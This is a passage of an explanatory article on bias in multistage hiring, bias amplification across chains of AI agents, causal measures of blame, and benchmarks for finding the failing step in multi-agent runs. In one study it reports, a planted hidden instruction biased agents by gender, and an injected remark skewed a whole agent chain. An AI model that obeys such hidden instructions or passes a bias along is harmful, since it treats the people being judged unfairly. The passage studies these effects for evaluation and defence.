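Personnel psychologists have estimated how such gaps grow, mostly by calculation. *Predicting adverse impact and mean criterion performance in multistage selection* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2006) presents a method for calculating the expected adverse impact ratio after each stage from the average score differences between groups, the correlations among the tests and the pass rates. The method assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group.

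In the main example, 70% of applicants are White, 20% Black and 10% Asian. 60% of all applicants pass a questionnaire about their backgrounds. Half of those pass a cognitive ability test combined with a measure of conscientiousness, and a third of those who remain pass a structured interview. The ratios below compare each group with White applicants.

| Stage | Black, this stage | Black, so far | Asian, this stage | Asian, so far |
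|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background questionnaire | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| Ability and conscientiousness | 0.432 | 0.344 | 1.137 | 0.977 |
| Structured interview | 0.930 | 0.320 | 0.854 | 0.834 |

With 1,000 applicants, the company would hire about 83 of 700 White applicants, 10 of 100 Asian applicants and 8 of 200 Black applicants. Most of the Black–White gap arises at the second stage, mainly because the two groups' average scores on the cognitive test differ by one standard deviation. The comparison group has to stay the same at every stage. Asian applicants pass the second stage more often than White applicants, so the usual definition of the ratio would make them the comparison group there, and the product of the stage ratios would no longer equal the final ratio.

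The interview looks almost neutral for Black applicants because it comes at the end of the pipeline. Earlier selection narrows the average gap in interview scores from 0.23 standard deviations among all applicants to 0.06 among those who reach the interview. If the company gave the same interview first and again passed a third of people, the ratio would be about 0.77 under the same assumptions. That would fail the four-fifths rule, which the interview passes comfortably in its current position. An employer therefore cannot assume that a stage's ratio will stay the same if the stages are reordered.

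De Corte and colleagues found that it is often better to put the test with the largest group gap first than last. They compared the cognitive test and the interview, which predict job performance about equally well, for 1,000 applicants, 20% Black and 80% White. Every design hires about 200 people.

| First stage | Second stage | Black applicants' ratio | Testing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive test, passes 45% | Interview, passes 45% | 0.310 | $79,721 |
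| Interview, passes 45% | Cognitive test, passes 45% | 0.265 | $115,653 |
| Cognitive test, passes 33% | Interview, passes 67% | 0.251 | $68,333 |
| Interview, passes 33% | Cognitive test, passes 67% | 0.332 | $111,667 |

The expected performance of the people hired is almost identical in all four. With equal pass rates, giving the cognitive test first produces a better ratio because it reduces the later gap on the interview from 0.23 to about 0.06. Giving the interview first reduces the gap on the cognitive test only from 1.00 to 0.96. But the advantage disappears if the two measures are uncorrelated, and reverses if the cognitive test is much stricter than the interview. De Corte and colleagues warn against treating the order as a general rule. Sackett and Roth (1996), in *Multi-stage selection strategies*, had already concluded from simulations that the merits of different strategies could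 not be summed up simply.

None of the 22 designs that De Corte and colleagues compared came close to a ratio of 0.80. The best design reached 0.456 by relying more on the conscientiousness measure, but it lowered the expected performance of the people hired. The exact ratios are uncertain because the inputs vary between employers. When De Corte and colleagues drew the inputs at random 10,000 times, the ratio for one three-stage design ranged from about 0.20 to 0.51 in the middle 90% of draws. The ranking of the designs was much more stable. The three-stage design had a higher ratio than the same tests in reverse order in 99.8% of draws.

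*Multistage Selection Strategies* (Finch, Edwards and Wallace, 2009) simulated 43 strategies with a wider range of tests. Hiring more minority applicants still lowered predicted performance in many scenarios, but some strategies managed the trade-off much better than others, and better than those researchers had previously recommended.

The gaps in all these studies come from human-designed tests and American applicants. An AI model that scores CVs could have larger or smaller gaps, and its scores might correlate more closely with the next model's. Multiplying the stage ratios would still work, but the employer would have to calculate them from its own records.

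### False alarms from small numbers

A calculated ratio is an average over many rounds of hiring, and the actual ratio in a single round can be far from it. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated two-hurdle hiring from groups with identical distributions of ability, so any violation of the 4/5ths rule was a false alarm. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority group, false alarms occurred 10–35% of the time when the tests passed 30% or 10% of people.

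Even when every stage is fair, chance can produce an unequal outcome if few people are hired. Suppose 24 of 200 applicants belong to the minority and two stages each pass 30% of people, which leaves 18 hires. On average, about two of them would come from the minority. If two do, the minority's selection rate is 0.92 times the majority's, but if only one does, it is 0.43 times. Chance alone produces one or none about a third of the time.

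One safeguard against false alarms is to check whether the violation would disappear if the employer had hired one more minority applicant and one fewer majority applicant. In this example, it disappears when the employer hired one minority applicant but not when it hired none, so the false alarm rate drops from 33% to 9%. Another safeguard is to test any violation for statistical significance, which markedly reduced false alarms in the simulations.

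But a significance test can also miss real discrimination in a small pool. Here, even hiring no minority applicants would not be significant at the usual 5% level, because chance alone produces that result 9% of the time. The test would therefore never flag this pool, whether or not there was discrimination. The company with ten hires has the same problem, and would need to combine several rounds before its final ratio was informative. Its CV screen handles 1,000 people at a time, so the test could detect a gap there much sooner.

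A cognitive test followed by a structured interview violated the four-fifths rule about 75% of the time when the differences between groups were realistic. The ratio of selection rates alone doesn't show why a violation occurred. Roth and colleagues caution that a violation can reflect chance, a real difference in scores, an unfair process or a combination of these.

### Bias in chains of agents

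Agents that pass on their reasoning could also pass on a preference for one group, and two studies from 2026 test whether that preference grows from one agent to the next. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) gave groups of agents 70 scenarios, such as a visa application or an organ transplant, each with three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. Each agent read the earlier agents' reasoning and then divided 100% among the candidates according to who should have priority.

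Li and colleagues measured how unequal this division was with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all three candidates get the same share. They divided each later agent's average Gini by the first agent's to get a relative Gini. If the first agent gives the candidates 60%, 20% and 20%, and the last gives them 70%, 20% and 10%, the relative Gini is 1.5.

The relative Gini rose along a simple chain of four identical agents for all eight models tested. Giving the agents different professions or tasks did not prevent the rise, although an agent told to reflect critically on the earlier answers sometimes reduced it for a while. In a longer system, where each agent could read the output of several others, the relative Gini reached 2.04 with GPT-4o mini, 1.20 with DeepSeek-R1, and 1.44 with a mixture of the two.

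These figures show that the agents' preferences became stronger, but not necessarily that the gap between groups grew. If a chain strongly favoured a young candidate in one scenario and an old one in the next, the relative Gini would rise without any overall bias by age. When Li and colleagues examined the final choices of one chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents, they found that it tended to favour younger people, women and Black people. But the prompts told agents to consider age, race and gender, which a hiring company would normally forbid. Most of the models also date from 2024 or early 2025.

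In one of their examples, agents using a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, divided their support evenly among three visa applicants until the researchers added a sentence saying that young people often make innovative achievements. The first agent then strongly favoured the youngest applicant, and later agents treated its reasoning as confirmation. This is a single scenario, but it suggests how a remark in a retrieved document could bias a whole chain of agents.

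Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured a gap between groups directly. They asked agents to predict which students would fail a course, and planted a hidden instruction to favour female or male students in borderline cases. Their measure adds the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's, both relative to the same system without the instruction. A value of 0.10 could mean that the favoured group's rate fell by 10 percentage points while the other group's stayed the same.

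The longest pipeline has an agent that explains patterns in the data, an agent that makes predictions, a judge, and a conventional statistical model that receives no biased instruction. If the prediction agent and the statistical model agree on pass or fail, the system uses the statistical model's figure. Otherwise the judge decides. The table gives results for the mathematics course with instructions to favour female students.

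| Model | One agent biased at a time, effects added up | All three biased together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that agents together produce more bias than the sum of their separate biases. Their figures for this pipeline support this for only two of the five models, and for one of those, GPT-5.4, the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. For the other three, the combined effect was smaller than the sum.

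The pipeline's design could explain the result for Gemini-3. If only the prediction agent is biased, its unusual predictions conflict with the statistical model and go to a neutral judge. If only the judge is biased, it has few disputed cases to decide. When both are biased, the prediction agent creates more disputes and the judge settles them in the same direction. The effect of each agent's bias would then depend on the other's, so testing the agents one at a time would underestimate the risk.

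The statistical model still helped. When only the prediction agent was biased, the average shift across the five models was 74% smaller than in a pipeline without the statistical model and the judge. Even when every agent was biased, Gemini-3's shift was 0.366, compared with 0.497 in the shorter pipeline.

The evidence comes from two small sets of student records, with 395 and 649 students. The agents made predictions for only a fifth of them, about 79 students in the mathematics data. The largest shift in the second set was about half as large as in the first. Wu and colleagues used one wording of the instruction for each direction of bias and looked only at gender. Because they planted the bias, the results partly measure how readily each model follows a hidden instruction. GPT-5.4's shifts may be small because it mostly ignored the instruction, in which case they reveal little about how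 it would pass on a bias learned in training.

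## What does it mean for one stage to have caused the outcome?

The simplest test of causation is the but-for test: an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose the hiring company splits its summary stage between two agents, a writer and a checker that compares the writer's text with the CV. The writer says Marta has two years' experience instead of nine, the checker misses the mistake, and the recruiter rejects her. The company would have hired her if either the writer had been accurate or the checker had caught the mistake. Both failures are therefore but-for causes, and the test gives no reason to pick one over the other.

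In other cases the test identifies no cause. Suppose there is no checker, and two agents make separate mistakes. The writer again gives Marta two years, and a credentials agent wrongly reports that she lacks a required bookkeeping certificate. The recruiter would reject her for either reason, so correcting only one mistake would not have changed the outcome. Neither mistake is therefore a but-for cause, although together they plainly explain the rejection.

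Richard Wright's NESS test, from legal theory, answers this problem by counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each of the two mistakes is a cause under this test. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the NESS test with a mathematical definition Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. Under that definition, roughly, an event can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it once some other facts were changed.

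### Degree of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's six voters has degree 1.

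When the checker misses the writer's error, k is 0 for both agents, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. When the writer and the credentials agent make separate mistakes, the analyst has to correct one before the rejection depends on the other, so k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2.

A degree of 1 means that the stage could have prevented the outcome by itself. The writer and the checker each have a degree of 1, so degrees are not shares of a total. A stage's degree falls when other stages do worse. If ten agents had each made a disqualifying mistake about Marta, each would have a degree of only 1/10.

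Filtering stages raise a further difficulty because an early rejection prevents a later stage from making its own mistake. Suppose the CV screen wrongly rejects Marta, and the test model has a marking fault that would have failed her anyway. The screen's error is not a but-for cause, yet the test model never saw her and so cannot have caused her rejection. Chockler and Halpern analyse a case with the same structure, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Under their definition, Suzy's throw is a cause but Billy's is not. By the same reasoning, the screen caused Marta's rejection and the test model has zero degree of responsibility.

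The screen's degree of responsibility depends on which imaginary situations the analyst accepts. If the analyst accepts one in which the screen passes Marta and the test model, despite its fault, does not reject her, then changing the screen's decision is enough to change the outcome, and the degree is 1. But a test model with that fault would have rejected her. If the analyst rules out the situation as unreasonable, the fault has to be removed before the outcome depends on the screen, and the degree is 1/2.

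### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a total effect among the stages. The analyst imagines correcting the faulty stages one after another, credits each with the change that occurs at its turn, and averages the credit over every possible order. For stage i among n stages, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here S is a set of stages the analyst has already corrected, and the sum covers every such set that excludes i. In Marta's case, v(S) is 1 if those corrections would have got her the job and 0 if not. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the stages in which exactly the stages in S come before i.

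The analyst can correct two stages in only two orders. When the checker has missed the writer's error, correcting either agent is enough to rescue Marta, and the second correction adds nothing. Each agent comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a value of 1/2. When the mistakes are separate, Marta is rescued only after the second correction. Each agent comes second in one of the two orders, so each again has a value of 1/2.

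The two measures differ in a combined case. Suppose the credentials agent gets the certificate wrong, the writer gets the experience wrong, and a checker that looks only at experience misses the writer's error. To change Marta's outcome, the analyst must correct the credentials agent and either the writer or the checker.

| Case | Stage | But-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
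|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error and missed check | Writer | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| | Checker | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two separate errors | Writer | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| | Credentials agent | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both combined | Credentials agent | No | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| | Writer | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| | Checker | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |

In the combined case, one other correction would make any of the three decisive, so their degrees of responsibility are equal. The credentials agent has the highest Shapley value because nothing can replace its correction, whereas the writer's and checker's corrections can replace each other. But the Shapley value is the same in the first two cases, even though the first needs only one repair and the second needs two. The degree of responsibility shows this difference, which an engineer would want to know.

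### What counts as normal

Both measures compare what a stage did with what it would normally have done, and someone has to decide what is normal. For the degree of responsibility, the analyst chooses an alternative action for each stage and which hypothetical situations to consider. Halpern builds normality into a refined definition of cause, because people's views of what is normal affect what they call a cause. Few people would say that the unopened CV caused Marta's rejection if no recruiter at the company ever opens one and nobody expects it, but many would if opening CVs is standard practice.

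The Shapley value requires choosing a baseline. In Marta's case, the baseline is the faulty version of each stage, which is compared with a correct version. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Their baseline used Llama 3 8B, a small model, in all four modules. They then measured performance for all 16 ways of assigning either Llama 3 8B or a second model to each module. A module's value is therefore the improvement from replacing Llama 3 8B in that module, and a stronger baseline would probably have made most of the values smaller.

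*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests agents with and without each of five components, covering all 32 combinations. In an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model, the planning component had a Shapley value of −0.057 on school mathematics problems, so adding it lowered accuracy by almost 6 percentage points on average. The agent with all five components solved 24% of the problems, while one with only tools, reasoning and reflection solved 43%. Someone who treated the full agent as the baseline and looked only for faults inside each component might never consider removing the planner.

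The number of combinations doubles with every stage. Ten stages have 1,024, and each needs enough runs to give a reliable average.

### Two definitions of the failing step

Researchers who study failed agent runs usually want to name a single step as the cause, and they define that step in two main ways. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have reversed the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* defines the failing step as the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails. Under either definition, the agent that acted at that step is responsible.

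The two definitions can pick out different agents in the same run. Suppose Marta's application goes through six steps.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader | Extracts the correct dates from the CV |
| 2 | Writer | Writes "two years" instead of nine |
| 3 | Matcher | Marks Marta as below the five-year minimum |
| 4 | Formatter | Lays out the page |
| 5 | Checker | Could open the CV, but approves the page without doing so |
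| 6 | Recruiter | Sees only the page and rejects her |

Correcting either step 2 or step 5 would have got Marta the job. The decisive error is the writer's at step 2, because it came first. But the checker could still have corrected the figure after step 2, so failure became inevitable only at step 5, after which no one with access to the CV remained. Under the definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, step 5 is therefore the failing step and the checker is the responsible agent. Without a checker, failure would have been inevitable at step 2, and the writer would be responsible under both definitions.

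Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, look for the first failure from which the agents do not recover. In one real run, a web-browsing agent failed to get a document at step 3. The orchestrator switched to a file-handling agent, which downloaded the document but at step 33 tried to open it at an address that did not exist. Zhang and colleagues had blamed the browsing agent at step 3. Barke and colleagues blame the file agent at step 33 and treat the earlier label as a misdiagnosis, because the system recovered from the first problem. But if the browsing agent had obtained the document at step 3, the run might never have needed the file agent, so both labels could be right under their own definitions.

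Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, marked the decisive error and the point of no return in 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median point of no return at around step 12. In 39% of the runs no step lay between the two, so the definitions would agree. In 239 runs the agent had more than ten steps to recover. One agent tried to enter a code repository with a command that failed without an error message, and then built a website in the wrong folder. The annotators put the decisive error at step 2 and the point of no return at step 6, but no sign of trouble appeared until step 23.

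Even at step 23, the agent could presumably have copied the finished pages into the repository. Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable only in the sense that they saw no recovery. Taken literally, a rule that every feasible continuation must fail would often place the failing step near the end of a run, because a language model's output is partly random, so a lucky correction is nearly always possible. The analyst has to decide how unlikely a recovery must be to count as infeasible.

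The decisive-error definition is itself ambiguous about how to treat the steps after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust those steps "to ensure correctness". Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same definition but let the later steps unfold from the correction. The difference matters when the writer and the credentials agent make separate mistakes. If the analyst also corrects the later steps, correcting the earlier mistake rescues Marta, and that mistake is decisive. If the later agent repeats its mistake, no single correction rescues her, and the run has no decisive error.

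For such runs, *DCFA* chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most. That helps when failure can be partial, but Marta either gets the job or does not, and correcting either mistake alone would still leave her without it. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) avoids the problem by labelling a set of steps that contributed to the failure. For example, if an agent repeats a failed search, the set includes every attempt after the first.

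People or models often judge what a correction would have done without trying it. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) read the failed run, its outcome, and suggestions from three language models, but did not have to carry out any correction. Liao and colleagues have a model assess each possible repair. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* describes a method that does rerun the system, but it checks only the next three steps, because many failures come from the system's design and even a good correction may not lead to success. Such a rerun can show that a correction improved those steps, but not that the whole run would have succeeded.

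### Replacing one stage's output

A substitution test corrects a stage's output and reruns the later stages. Nushi and colleagues proposed this test for their captioning system, in which a detector lists words for what is in the image, a language model writes candidate captions without seeing the image, and a reranker chooses among them. They tried the test on 1,000 images, and crowdworkers supplied the corrections and rated the final captions.

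| What the workers repaired | Satisfactory captions | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% | |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% | +11.3 |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% | −0.7 |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% | +10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | +1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | +15.8 |
| All three components | 86.9% | +29.1 |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help most, but improving the reranker did. Correcting the list of activities did not help. Performance fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance, but some captions did get worse. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the word, the language model was left with a teddy bear wearing glasses, to which it assigned a low probability, so it wrote a caption about a person instead.

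The gain from the language model was small, but the workers only removed captions that were badly worded or implausible, and most of those captions had other faults too. The result shows that this filter does little, not that a better language model would also do little. Nushi and colleagues recommend pairing any improvement to the detector with a more capable language model, because the existing one wasted many of the detector's corrections.

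Two components interact when the effect of repairing one depends on whether the other works. In the captioning system, the gains from repairing each of the three components separately add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from repairing everything, so the interactions were small on average. They were larger for some images. In 19.2% of cases, most workers found no suitable caption among the reranker's top ten, so even a perfect reranker would have had none to choose, and those images need a repair earlier in the pipeline.

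Interactions also make the order of repair matter. Suppose a team repairs one stage at a time and keeps only the changes that improve the final result. If the writer and the credentials agent both make disqualifying mistakes about the same applicants, repairing the writer first changes nothing for those applicants, and the team may discard a repair it needs. If a checker could have caught the writer's errors, whichever of the two the team repairs first gets credit for the whole improvement, and repairing the other seems to add nothing. Repairs to later stages can also go out of date when an earlier stage changes. When Nushi and colleagues repaired several components, workers had to correct each later one again on its new input, because a correction made for the old word list might not suit the new one.

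A null result is therefore weak evidence that a component is sound. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, records such a result as "unresolved" whenever a later component could be hiding the benefit. He tested an investment agent, which contained no language model, in a simulated market that switched between boom, stagnation and crisis. One component estimated the state of the market, and a generator used the estimate to produce scenarios of future returns. Replacing the estimate with the true state produced no detectable improvement, although the estimates were poor. But the generator preserved only 29% of the true difference in average returns between boom and crisis, so it would have lost most of the information in even a perfect estimate. Bypassing the generator did improve the results.

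Improving a component by its own standards may not improve the outcome. Alzahrani altered the generator so that its scenarios differed much more between boom and crisis, but the agent's risk-adjusted returns did not detectably improve, partly because the change made the difference too large. Repairing two of the generator's outputs together raised those returns more than repairing any one output. But the evidence that the two repairs reinforced each other is weak, because it comes from six simulated runs and the estimate is compatible with no interaction.

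With language-model agents, a rerun can also succeed by luck. Suppose the writer in Marta's case makes its mistake in one run out of 20. If an engineer rewords the reader's output at step 1 and reruns the later steps, the writer will get Marta's experience right 95% of the time, and the engineer might conclude that the reader was at fault. But rerunning the same steps with no correction would succeed just as often. A fair test compares many corrected reruns with many uncorrected ones.

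### Duty, foresight and the ability to act

Causal methods identify changes that would have altered the outcome, but nobody had any reason to make many of them. In the six-step example, the formatter could also have saved Marta by changing "two" to "nine" while laying out the page. Its failure to do so is as much a but-for cause as the checker's. The checker seems more responsible because checking was its job, which we know from the pipeline's design, not from any rerun. The rule about missed checks in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* takes such duties into account, but the paper's formula does not. If step 5 had been a program that deleted the CV on schedule, the formula would make that program responsible for Marta's rejection, even though it did what it should.

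Foreseeability depends on what someone knew or should have known. Chockler and Halpern handle it with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations a person considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which one. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have zero, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

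The same calculation applies to the recruiter in the original case, who could have opened Marta's CV and did not. If the recruiter believed that 2% of such rejections rested on a wrong figure, and that opening the CV would correct each of them, the degree of blame is 0.02, although the degree of responsibility is 1. But if the vendor had warned that one figure in five was wrong for applicants with long careers, the degree of blame is 0.2 when judged by what the recruiter should have known. Chockler and Halpern make this point with a doctor whose patient dies from a side effect that is well documented in the medical literature but unknown to the doctor. The formula works with any state of knowledge, and choosing which one to use is a legal or moral question.

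The ability to act is harder to include. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and a person's alternative actions out of their definitions, although they consider both necessary for moral judgements. A substitution test also ignores whether a stage could have acted differently. Suppose the checker had received only the writer's page and not the CV. If the tester replaced its approval with a correct objection, Marta would get the job, so the checker would appear to be a cause, even though it had no means of finding the error. The employee who decided what the checker would receive could have prevented this by including the CV. That decision is not a step in the trace, so an analyst who considers only the recorded steps will not test it.

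## How well can the failing stage be found from the record?

Correcting a stage and rerunning the rest of the pipeline takes time, and may be impossible for a past decision if the model or data have changed. An analyst therefore often has only the trace to identify which agent and step were responsible for a failure.

Researchers test a method on runs that experts have already labelled. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which the method picks the same agent as the experts, and step accuracy is the share in which it picks exactly the same step. Agent accuracy is usually higher because a run has fewer agents than steps. If a writing agent acts at steps 2, 7 and 11 and makes the decisive error at step 2, a method that picks step 7 gets the agent right but the step wrong.

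Some agents also fail much more often than others, so a method can do fairly well by naming the agent that fails most often. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs from five sources. Always naming the agent most often at fault in each source, without reading any traces, would be right 40% of the time.

### The Who&When benchmark

The field began in 2025 with Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built around their definition of the decisive error. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. In 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team of agents for each question. The other 58, which have up to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team with an orchestrator and specialists for tasks such as web browsing and reading files.

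Three experts divided the runs among themselves and labelled each failure with the agent responsible, the step and the reason. They marked 15–30% of their own labels as uncertain and discussed those until all three agreed. Each expert then checked another's labels. The work took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure. Because the experts settled differences by discussion, the final labels look more certain than their first judgements were.

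Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the failing step using three methods. It read the whole trace at once, read one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining trace contained the mistake. The averages below give equal weight to short and long runs, and to tests where GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
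|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The paper's headline accuracies are 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the failing step, but no single method achieved both. Reading the whole record at once helped GPT-4o compare the agents, but it picked the exact step less often than chance. On the long runs, its guess was within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time. In the longest runs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never identified the correct step.

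Zhang and colleagues suggest that the methods are more useful for finding patterns across many runs. In Magentic-One, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as making the most decisive errors. That might be enough for an engineer choosing what to repair. But a method that always named the web-browsing agent would also have passed this test.

### Accuracy in late 2026

Newer models do much better with simple prompts. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on 63 short and 28 long runs, about half of the Who&When benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on short runs, at 52%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on long runs, at 39%. With only 28 long runs, each one accounts for almost four percentage points of the long-run score.

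Other researchers have kept older models and improved the method. The table compares the methods' step accuracy on all 184 runs when they have no access to the correct answer. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network, and EMFA, by Liao and colleagues, models how errors spread.

| Method | Short runs (126) | Long runs (58) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole trace at once | 13.5% | 3.5% |
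| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StepFinder | 29.6% | 23.0% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |

On the long runs, EMFA beats the best earlier method by 3.45 percentage points, which is two runs out of 58. The ranking of the leading methods is therefore uncertain, although the improvement since 2025 is clear.

### How the methods work

The simplest method gives a language model the task and the whole trace in one prompt and asks which agent and step caused the failure, and why. On the long Who&When runs, this used about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per run, compared with 88,000 for reading one step at a time. Which method works better depends on the traces. Reading one step at a time found more of the failing steps on Who&When, but on TraceElephant, the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, it found 17% of them, while reading everything at once found 28%.

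**Dependency graphs.** *DCFA* uses a language model to work out which steps depended on which. The model lists every step that looks even slightly wrong, then considers pairs of steps. It draws an arrow from an earlier step to a later one only if the later step would not have happened without the earlier one and the earlier one was plausibly enough to cause it. In Marta's six-step run, one arrow would lead from the writer's "two years" to the matcher's note that she was below the minimum, and another from that note to her rejection. No arrow would lead from the reader's correct dates to the writer's false figure, because correct dates would not plausibly produce it.

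The model uses the graph to propose a decisive error and then examines the steps connected to it. For each one, it corrects the trace up to that step, leaves the later steps unchanged, and estimates how close the outcome would come to the right answer. The resulting trace can contradict itself. With the first two steps corrected, Marta has nine years' experience at step 2 but is still below the five-year minimum at step 3, so the model has to guess which statement would determine the outcome. DCFA also needs the correct answer, which developers usually have during testing but not afterwards.

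**Scoring each step.** StepFinder uses a language model only to turn the text of each step, and the name of the agent, into lists of numbers. A small network reads these in both directions, so that its view of a step reflects what came before and after, and compares every step with every other. It then gives step t in a run of T steps the score

ℓₜ + βΔₜ + γbₜ, where bₜ = −(t − 1)/(T − 1).

Here ℓₜ is the network's estimate that the step is at fault, Δₜ measures how abruptly the run changes around that step, and bₜ lowers the score of later steps. The weights β and γ are fixed in advance, and the method picks the step with the highest score as the one at fault. With γ = 0.4, the weight used for short runs, the score would drop by 0.08 for the writer at step 2 of Marta's run and by 0.32 for the checker at step 5.

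The network's preference for early steps suits Who&When, which labels the earliest decisive error. Removing that preference lowered accuracy by almost three points on both short and long runs, but keeping it would hurt accuracy if the label went to the later checker that missed the mistake. Zhu and colleagues trained the network on 4,168 failed runs that a language model had made up. The network takes 0.61 seconds per short run, about a fifth of the time of the fastest prompting method. Its three highest-scoring steps include the labelled one in 60% of short runs and 30% of long ones, so a human investigator could use them as a shortlist.

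In EMFA, a language model finds the step where the failure became visible, such as a wrong final answer, and traces back through the steps that supplied its information. It then works forward again, marking where a deviation began, where agents only repeated it, and where it was corrected. This should distinguish the writer, which introduced the false figure, from the matcher, which only used it. EMFA also searches for loops, in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress, because such failures may not follow any flow of information. Each search yields at most two candidates, and the model predicts which repair would have prevented the failure.

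Without the loop search, EMFA's step accuracy on short runs fell from 50% to 33%, and without the search for spreading errors, it found the failing step in only one of the 58 long runs. EMFA worked better with GPT-4o than with three newer open-weight models. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, it scored 40% on short runs and 25% on long ones. Its detailed rules about who is to blame may fit GPT-4o, or the labels in Who&When, better than other settings.

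In the rerun method from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, a model examines the trace and picks up to three suspect steps. The method then replays the run up to each of these steps and changes the agent's input to steer it away from the supposed mistake, to see what happens next. On TraceElephant, this raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% when the correct answer was available, and from 26.1% to 27.6% when it was not.

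The gain is small for a method that needs a working copy of the system. *DoVer* (2025) also tests suspected causes by intervening in the run. It relies on saved states, called checkpoints, from which a run can restart. Adding checkpoints to existing agent systems took considerable engineering work.

### How much fuller records help

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that developers using such records could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the failures it studies. Suppose Marta's trace contains only outputs. It shows that the writer wrote "two years" and that the checker approved the page, but not whether the writer misread the correct dates or received wrong ones, or whether the checker had access to her CV.

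TraceElephant measures the effect of this missing information. A program placed between the agents and their language model stored every request and response without changing how the agents worked. The dataset contains 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and a software engineering agent. GPT-4o investigated each failure with different parts of the record removed, opening individual steps as needed.

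| Record available | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description of the system and its agents | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports a 76% improvement in step accuracy, a relative gain from 17% to 30%. Agent accuracy improved by 22% on the same basis, and the paper concludes that finding the step depends more on full records than finding the agent does. In percentage points, the two gains are almost equal, at 13 for the step and 12 for the agent. Full records helped considerably by either measure, but GPT-4o still got the step wrong in seven out of ten runs when it had them.

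In Magentic-One, step accuracy was also higher for later failures, rising from 8% in the first third of the run to 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. An early planning mistake may look reasonable until much later, whereas a late failure often leaves an obvious contradiction nearby.

### What models rely on

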